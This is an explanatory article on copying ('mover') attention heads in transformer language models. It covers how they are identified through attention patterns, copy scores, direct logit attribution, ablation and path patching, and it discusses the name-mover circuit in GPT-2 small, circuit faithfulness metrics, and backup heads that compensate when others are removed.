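# Mover heads in language models: do a few attention heads do most of the copying?

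## How an attention head copies a token, and how such heads are found

A mover head is a unit in a language model that copies a token (a word or part of a word) from the input to the output. Language models produce text one token at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. Very often the right next token is already in the input, as when the model repeats a name from earlier in the sentence, quotes a line from a document the user pasted in, or reuses a number from the previous step of a calculation. A model shows copying behaviour when it outputs a token because that token appears earlier in its input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which units called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so any copying in these models has to pass through attention heads.

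Researchers disagree about how many heads do the copying. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, while the much larger OPT-66B has 4,608. If five heads do most of the copying, a researcher can study them one at a time, watch them while the model runs, or switch them off, which is impractical if hundreds share the work. Published answers differ partly because the models differ and partly because "most of the copying" can mean several things, so measurement has to come first.

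### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and the rest of the network works by adding more vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own. In each layer, attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain feed-forward networks) read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads can read from earlier positions, while MLP layers work on one position at a time.

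After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore usually report the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of 3 makes the right token about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, since the ratio of the two probabilities is e³.

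Much of the work on mover heads relies on writing each logit as a sum, with one term for every head and MLP layer. This is possible because the final vector is itself a sum and the unembedding is linear. A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the whole vector, but the sum stays exact if one holds the scaling factor at its value from the original run.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

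An attention head computes its output in three steps. It converts the vector at each position it can read into a shorter "value" vector. It takes a weighted average of those value vectors, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Then it converts the average back to full length and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. In symbols, the head's output at position *i* is

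$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the two conversion matrices. A head "attends" to a token when the weight on that token's position is large.

Elhage's group pointed out that this formula has two parts that one can study separately. The QK circuit sets the weights. The head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position it can read, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. The OV circuit, the product of the two conversion matrices, determines what the head adds to the stream for each token it attends to. In a mover head, the QK circuit must put the weight on the token to copy, and the OV circuit must turn that token's vector into one that raises the same token's logit.

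The separation can make a head favor incorrect phrases. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because what it writes depends only on the attended word "keep".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to find the heads in GPT-2 small that supply the missing name, which they called name movers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the last word of this sentence a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", 0.1 on "John" (both occurrences together) and 0.3 on other words. Suppose also that when the head attends to one name alone, its OV circuit adds 5 to that name's logit and 1 to the logit of every other name.

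| Attended token | Attention | Adds to "Mary" at full attention | Adds to "John" at full attention | Weighted, "Mary" | Weighted, "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| "John" | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| other words | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | | | **3.4** | **1.4** |

The QK circuit produced the second column, and the OV circuit followed by the unembedding produced the third and fourth. Multiplying the second column by the third and summing over the rows gives 3.4 for "Mary", and doing the same with the fourth gives 1.4 for "John", so the head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference. The boost of 1 that every name receives cancels out, so the contribution also equals (0.6 − 0.1) × (5 − 1). If the two attention weights were swapped, the same OV circuit would contribute −2.0.

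If the rest of the model adds 12.0 to the logit for "Mary" and 11.0 to the logit for "John", the final logits are 15.4 and 12.4. This head directly contributes two thirds of the 3.0 logit difference.

### Four kinds of evidence that a head copies

The easiest evidence to collect is the attention pattern. A researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the attention weights, and looks for heads that put a large weight on the token the model goes on to output. The weights show where the information could have come from, but not what the head did with it. A head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing.

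Experiments also suggest that attention weights alone are a poor guide to what a head does. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, searched 14 models for heads that they could switch off without hurting accuracy. The usual sign of an inactive head, a large average weight on the first token of the input, identified fewer than 5% of heads on average. When they also measured value vectors and head outputs, they found more than 12%. In eight of the 14 models, the best indicator was the size of a head's output relative to its layer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review earlier experiments in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns and got identical predictions, and in which deleting a token that received little attention sometimes did more damage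 than deleting one that received a lot.

Researchers test the other half of the mechanism, the OV circuit, on its own. Wang and colleagues used a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix as though the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. Over 1,000 samples, their name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

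Elhage's group used a more general statistic, the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, so a circuit whose eigenvalues are mostly positive copies on average. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads. They acknowledged two weaknesses in the measure. Some matrices with only positive eigenvalues still lower certain tokens' own scores, and some heads in somewhat larger models copied a blend of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the words themselves.

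A copy score measures what a head would write if it attended to a token, not whether it ever does so. In large models, the two often differ. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, removed heads from OPT-66B, starting with those that mattered least to its performance on 14 language tasks, and added up the copying scores of the remaining heads. The total fell quickly and steadily, so many heads that mattered little to the tasks were able to copy.

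Direct logit attribution measures what a head did on an actual input. It projects the head's output onto the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, which gave 2.0 in the worked example. One run of the model gives the figure for every head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this as a reason to prefer the logit difference to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

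Direct logit attribution counts only a head's direct effect on the output, so it can underrate or overrate a head. A head that affects where a later head attends may be essential and still score near zero. A head can also get a high score for a contribution that later heads mostly cancel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a four-layer model. The output of one first-layer head stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write roughly its negative and remove about 90% of it.

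Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts whose correct next word lined up with the early head's output, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the next word is "bottom". The method credited the head with favoring "bottom" over "top". But the credit did not change when they fed the head unrelated text in place of the prompt, so the head could not have been using the prompt. They recommend testing across prompts with different right answers and pairing the method with interventions. They studied one head in one small model and leave open how often this happens elsewhere.

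The remaining kind of evidence comes from interventions. Ablating a head means replacing its output while the model runs and seeing what changes. There are three kinds of replacement, and the invented example shows how they differ, assuming the rest of the model behaves exactly as before.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. The logit for "Mary" falls to 12.0 and the logit for "John" to 11.0, so the difference drops from 3.0 to 1.0. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang's group found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

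Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Suppose those inputs are similar sentences with other names. The average output then raises "Mary" and "John" by about 1 each, like any other name, and the logits become 13.0 and 12.0. The logit difference is 1.0 again, but the model has kept the head's general push towards names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the experiment tests. Wang's group averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the task depends on.

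Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other input, and the choice of that input can change the size of the effect. If the other input is a sentence about Alice and Tom, the logit difference is 1.0, as before. If it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the replacement pushes towards "John" by 2.0, the logit difference falls to −1.0, and the model gives the wrong name. The measured drop doubles from 2.0 to 4.0, although the head is the same. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs among the choices that published ablations often leave unstated. A different choice can also reorder a ranking of heads.

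Unlike the other evidence, ablation measures a component's effect on behaviour, including the effect that runs through later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call this the total effect, as opposed to the direct effect that logit attribution measures. In a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though removing a component can also disrupt later ones that depend on it. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the lost contribution. A small ablation effect is thus weak evidence that a head was doing little.

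Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain which heads ablation finds. If the output needs head A *and* head B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so the experiment finds both. If A *or* B is enough, ablating either one changes nothing, so the experiment finds neither. Running the experiment backwards helps in the second case. The researcher starts from an input on which the model fails, patches in one head's output from a run on which it succeeds, and looks for heads that restore the right answer. Both directions are called activation patching, and the one that breaks the behaviour is also called resample ablation. Either way, the result covers only the difference between the two inputs. If "Mary" is swapped for "Alice", the experiment finds the heads that handle which name it is, but misses heads that would do the same for any name.

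### How many heads, and how much of the copying

The fraction of a model's heads that pass these tests is easy to confuse with the share of the behaviour those heads account for. If only 5% of heads copy, they could do nearly all of the copying or just a tenth of it. A finding that a set of heads accounts for 80% of the logit difference is unremarkable if the set contains half the model's heads.

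Both figures also depend on what is counted in the total. The circuit that Wang's group proposed for the name task has 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. They describe it as 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and most heads in the circuit matter at only one or two positions in the sentence.

Whether a behaviour looks concentrated or diffuse can depend on the denominator used to calculate each head's share, because contributions can be positive or negative. If three heads add +4, +1 and −2 to a logit difference, the net is 3 and the top head supplies 133% of it, but the same head supplies only 57% of the total of the absolute values, 7. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examined 18 models in pieces much finer than heads (single feed-forward units and single channels of attention heads) and found that the contributions pushing away from the predicted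 token typically came to seven times the net. Measured against the absolute total, one prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 pieces. Measured against the net, it depended on dozens, and in the paper's main model 53 pieces supplied 90% of a prediction.

Top-k ablation puts the fraction and the share on one curve. The researcher ranks the heads by some score, ablates the top one, then the top two, then the top three, and records the logit difference each time. If D(k) is the logit difference with the top k heads gone, the share of the behaviour lost is

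$$S(k) = \frac{D(0) - D(k)}{D(0)}$$

and one plots it against k divided by the total number of heads. With invented numbers again: if ablating five of 144 heads takes the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.6, then 3.5% of the heads account for 80% of the behaviour, and the curve climbs steeply and flattens. If the same loss takes 50 heads, the curve climbs slowly and the copying is spread out. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking of circuits in the same way, as a trade-off between size and performance: recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components impresses them more than 90% with 10%.

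This kind of curve needs a comparison, since ablating enough heads of any kind will wreck a model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, makes the usual one. For every k up to half the heads in the model, its experiment zeroed the top k heads of a ranking, then zeroed k heads drawn at random from outside the top sets, repeating the random draw five times. The gap between the two curves is the evidence that the ranking picked out heads that matter more than random ones.

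Errors in the ranking also distort the curve. A poor ranking that scatters the important heads through the list will make a concentrated behaviour look diffuse. The curve tests only whether heads are necessary. Keeping the top k heads and ablating everything else tests whether they are sufficient, and the two experiments can disagree. In Oskin's main model, 13 pieces were necessary to a prediction, meaning that removing them changed it, while eight were sufficient to produce it with everything else at that position set to zero.

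### Where the expectation of sparsity came from

The idea that a few heads do the important work predates the study of mover heads and came from attempts to make models smaller. In 2019 two groups reported that they could delete many heads from a trained transformer with little loss in performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), only eight made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. When they deleted many heads together, they could remove only about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, a text-classification model, before performance fell sharply.

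Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model. This lowered its score on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 from about 30. The last heads removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. But Voita's group kept training the model while they pruned it, and some surviving heads took over functions from the deleted ones. For example, heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. This probably explains much of the difference between the nearly 80% of heads they removed and Michel's 20%. Their result shows that the model can manage with ten heads after further training, but it doesn't show that the original model used only ten.

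Bansal and colleagues ranked the 4,608 heads of the large language model OPT-66B by how sensitive its output was to each, then removed them, least important first, without further training. Average accuracy over the 14 tasks barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The heads that scored well on copying and on finding earlier occurrences of a token overlapped with the important ones, though Bansal's group do not claim a causal link. More readily than any other result, this one suggests that a large model relies on a small core of heads.

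The other 70% are not necessarily idle. Michel and colleagues called most heads redundant "given the rest of the model", and that qualification matters because if two heads do the same job, you can delete either one but perhaps not both. Whether a head is idle can also depend on the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite a head that other researchers could switch off without effect on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. They selected their own 12% separately for each input, so a head counted as idle on one question may be active on the next.

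The measure also matters, because most of these studies scored accuracy, which changes only when the model's answer does. The head in the worked example supplied two thirds of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Zeroing it still leaves "Mary" ahead by 1.0, so the model gives the right name and a pruning study based on accuracy would count the head as dispensable.

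## The name movers of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by starting at the model's output and locating the heads that write the missing name there. They then worked back to the heads that determine where the name movers attend. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests methods for predicting the effects of removing heads from a model, uses Wang and colleagues' groups of copying heads as its known reference circuit.

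### The task

The task is indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, then names one of them again as the person giving something, and the model has to predict the other's name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Wang's group generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in names at random from a list of 100. The correct name comes first in some sentences and second in others.

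Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's mean probability was only 49%, and since the wrong name gets very little, about half the probability goes to words that are neither name. The logit difference compares only the two names, so the study explains how the model chooses between them but not why it expects a name there at all.

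Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find every name so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small roughly follows these steps, using a different group of heads for each. They chose the task partly because it has a simple solution, so its circuit (the set of components responsible for the behaviour) may be simpler than most.

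### Path patching

Ablating a head measures its total effect, including how later heads respond, so ablation alone is not enough to identify the heads that write the name. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to break that total into parts. It changes a head's output along one chosen route through the model and blocks the other routes.

Each test pairs an ordinary task sentence, such as the one about Mary and John, with a sentence that uses the same template but three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". No name repeats in the second sentence, so it has no right answer. Any behavior of a head that depends only on a name coming next should appear in both.

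To measure one head's direct effect on the output, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the Mary sentence again, but give the head under test its output from the Alice sentence. Hold every other head at its output from the Mary sentence, and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Save the resulting residual stream at the last word, just before the model converts it to logits.
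4. Run the model on the Mary sentence once more, insert the saved vector, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

Step 2 freezes the later heads, so the change can reach the output only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The last step matters when the target is another head, though it seems redundant here because the saved vector already fixes the logits. In that case, the researcher saves the second head's query vector in step 3, inserts it in step 4, and lets everything after it run freely. This measures the effect that the first head has on the answer by changing where the second head attends.

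Neither direct logit attribution nor path patching counts the effects a head has through later heads. Path patching does count effects that pass through MLP layers, and it compares a head's output with its output on another sentence instead of with zero.

Wang's group ran the test for every head at the last word, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads had a large effect, all in the last three layers. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise, so these two normally push against the right name. Wang's group called them negative name movers.

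### Do the three heads copy?

Path patching shows that a head matters to the choice between the names, but not how. A head could favour "Mary" by copying it, or by recognising the repeated name and making that name less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and they ran two tests of this guess.

The first test used the task sentences. At the last word, the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Across 500 sentences, Wang's group then compared the attention a head gave each name with the projection of its output onto that name's unembedding vector. The correlation was above 0.81. The comparison included the wrong name too, so when one of these heads attended more to "John", it tended to write more strongly towards "John". A head that found the right answer in some other way and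 then promoted it would not write more strongly towards the wrong name when it attended more to that name. The projections leave out the normalisation before the unembedding, so they are not true logit contributions, though Wang's group found that approximate corrections gave similar results.

The second test was the copy score, on which all three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The copy score is calculated from the head's weights and a single name's vector, so the strong correlation in the first test is unlikely to be a side effect of how the task sentences are built. Both tests used only names, so they support the claim that these heads copy names but leave open whether they copy anything else.

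### How the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers

If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, their attention determines whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John". Attention depends on keys and queries, but the keys probably contribute little to this choice. A head can't attend to later tokens, so the model computes the key for "Mary", near the start of the sentence, without any information that "John" will appear again. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching with the name movers' queries as the target.

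Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When Wang's group patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The group called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, because they normally keep the name movers from attending to the subject of the sentence.

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51 on it. They could be passing on either of two facts: which name is repeated, or where its first occurrence stands. To separate these, Wang's group ran the model on the original sentence but gave the four heads their outputs from altered sentences. For the Mary sentence, the alterations look like this:

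- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" has the repeated name in the same position, but it is an unrelated name.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but its first occurrence is in the other position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both the name and the position.

Combining such changes gives six conditions. The table shows the logit difference in each, where a negative number means the wrong name had the higher logit.

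| Which name the four heads' outputs mark as repeated | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| The original one | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated one | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other one | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two facts contribute almost independently. Let $P$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let $T$ be 1, 0 or −1 going down the rows. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

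fits the table with a mean error of about 7% of the starting value. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The position seems to be relative, such as "the same number of words back", because lengthening the text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56).

In the bottom right cell, where the outputs of only four heads are replaced, the model prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers still copy the name they attend to, but they now attend to the first "John".

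The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Wang's group traced this information to heads that act at the second "John" and attend either to the first "John" or to the word after it. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that encoded the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Replacing them with outputs that encoded a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much.

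He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name repeats, and replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last word of one sentence with those from the other. A replacement succeeded if the model switched to the other sentence's answer. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs, and the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had three heads. No single head or pair among all 144 heads was enough. In five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, two heads were enough.

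Heads can do well on this kind of test without copying the name. Wang's group reversed the answer by replacing only the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, while the name movers went on copying. A study that ranks heads by their control over the answer could therefore rank the copying heads low.

### The full circuit, with 26 or 28 heads

In their preprint, Wang and colleagues list 26 heads in seven classes:

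| Class | Heads | What they do in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the right name and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Supply the name mainly when the name movers are gone |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
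| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |

In the abstract of the conference version (ICLR 2023), Wang and colleagues give 28 heads, also in seven classes. They had already given 28 in their abstract for NeurIPS 2022, so the larger number isn't a late correction. The abstracts don't explain the difference. It may not affect the copying heads, because *ObserverBench* uses exactly the 13 heads in the first three rows.

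A difference of two heads in the total doesn't mean much, because the total depends partly on a cutoff. Wang's group counted a head as a backup if its effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed. They call their choice of eight backups arbitrary, but say the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

Both counts also leave out the MLP layers, which stayed active in all the tests of the circuit. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first had little effect, but knocking out all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads don't do the task on their own.

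### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether a list of 26 heads is the right one. All three use $F$, the average logit difference over the task sentences. $F(M)$ is its value for the whole model, and $F(C)$ is its value when the researcher mean-ablates every head outside the circuit $C$, using averages from the sentences with three unrelated names.

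A circuit $C$ is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model $M$, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the logit difference. For the 26-head circuit the gap was 0.46, since its logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose that a model has two identical circuits for a task and that either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when one damages both in the same way. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

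$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where the backslash means "without". In the example, let $K$ be the circuit that the researcher found. Removing it from the circuit leaves nothing, while the model without it still performs the task with the duplicate, so the score is large and exposes the gap.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and there are even more if each head is counted separately at each position, as Wang's group did, so they could not test them all. They tried three ways of choosing $K$, the set of heads to remove. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing one whole class of heads at a time. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the score, reached 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Removing the same few heads from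 the circuit and the model therefore left their logit differences almost as far apart as those of a model that does the task and one that doesn't. One set the search found contained heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three different classes. Wang's group could not interpret these sets and concluded that their circuit fails the hardest completeness tests.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no heads it doesn't need. Removing a head alone may have little effect if other heads can substitute for it, so the criterion requires only that each head $v$ matters in some context. There must be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a clear difference. All the heads passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the effects varied widely. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference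 was 0.24, and putting head 8.10 back raised it to 1.01. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, Wang's group reported a difference of at most 0.04.

Wang's group also built a simpler circuit for comparison, with the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes. This circuit has 13 heads, and its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the full 26-head circuit. It did much worse on completeness when the group removed random subsets of heads or whole classes, because the full model kept performing after the simpler circuit had failed. Under the greedy search, though, the two circuits did about equally badly. So 13 heads are enough to reproduce the model's average behaviour, but even 26 are not enough to account for how it responds when heads are removed.

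The 87% is also sensitive to small changes in the test procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports several such variations on the same circuit. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When the later experiment ablated connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Sentences with the repeated name first scored higher than those with it second, and a larger reference set raised the score.

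Scores on individual sentences also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The percentage becomes unstable when the full model's logit difference on a sentence is close to zero, which probably explains the most extreme scores but not the wide middle range. A circuit can therefore average 87% while overshooting the full model on some sentences and undershooting it on others.

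Later papers don't always define faithfulness and completeness the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) rescales faithfulness so that 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the score of the full model. Its completeness test ablates the circuit and checks that the rest of the model does no better than a model with everything ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 0. This amounts to the older criterion with $K$ set to the whole circuit. The test would detect a complete duplicate of the circuit, but a circuit could pass it and still fail the kind of greedy search that the name circuit failed.

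### Do the same heads copy on other inputs?

The results so far come from one family of sentences. Wang and colleagues varied it by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. Both names then occur twice, so the second of the three steps would discard both. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead did not hurt performance (the logit difference was 3.64, with 0.4% errors), so the second "Mary" caused the drop, not the extra text.

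The drop supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeated names. But GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of these sentences, where the three steps give no answer, so the algorithm is at best a partial description of how the model chooses. Wang's group noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the original sentences, but did not work out how the model resolves the conflict. The same heads might combine their signals in a way that usually favours the right name, or heads outside the circuit might help.

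Wang's group went further and removed the names altogether. They gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, so that the right next token in the repeat was whatever had followed the current one the first time. Most of the name movers and backup name movers also wrote towards the right token here, and the negative name movers wrote against it, so these heads evidently copy more than names.

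Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with a question-answering task, Colored Objects. A prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and first confirmed that it has the same kinds of heads as GPT-2 small for the name task. Then they ran path patching on both tasks and kept the heads in the top 2% at each stage.

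The two tasks together involved 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) appeared in both. The tasks shared the heads that detect repetition and most of the mover heads, but different heads steered the movers. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers its score. In Colored Objects, three other heads collect information from the question and steer the movers towards the right colour. When Merullo's group stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.9% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not change accuracy.

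Without intervention, the model's accuracy on this task is only 49.6%, though it always answers with one of the three colours offered. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and every answer that had been right stayed right. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

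The experimenters had to use the right answer to point the heads at the wrong colours, so the gain in accuracy is evidence about how the heads connect, not a better way to run the model. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as one would predict from the name task. The negative mover's 78.1% is weaker evidence about these connections, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to and could raise accuracy without involving the movers.

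The 78% figure depends on the 2% cutoff, and Merullo's group say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They note that the circuit other researchers found in GPT-2 small for judging which of two numbers is greater shares essentially no heads with the name circuit, so not every pair of tasks produces this much overlap. The shared heads also ranked differently in importance on the two tasks. Head 18.5 mattered much more for names, while head 15.14 was the most important mover for colours. Many heads in the last third of GPT-2 medium contributed something to the copying.

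## Backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed

Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small barely changes its answers. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed them in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Yet by direct logit attribution, the same three heads add 2.52 to the logit difference of the intact model. The name movers therefore look unimportant under ablation, even though direct attribution assigns them nearly all of the logit difference.

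Other heads make up most of the loss, including the eight that Wang's group called backup name movers. Zeroing the two groups separately and then together gives these drops in the logit difference:

| Heads zeroed | Drops from zeroing each head alone, added up | Drop from zeroing them all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

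Zeroing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage that the separate effects predict. Even then, about half of the logit difference survives.

Wang and colleagues reported somewhat different figures. Their logit difference started at 3.56 and fell by only 5% when they removed the name movers, compared with 11% for Gong's group. The results probably differ because Wang's group used mean ablation and 15 sentence templates, while Gong's group used zero ablation and a single template.

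### An example with two redundant heads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's logit difference is 3.0. Head A writes 1.8 of it, and head B, in a later layer, writes 0.2. An unrelated head C writes 0.5, and the rest of the model writes the remaining 0.5. Ablating A makes B write 1.6 instead of 0.2. Nothing else changes in response to an ablation.

| Heads ablated | A writes | B writes | C writes | Rest | Logit difference | Drop |
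|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | |
| A | 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

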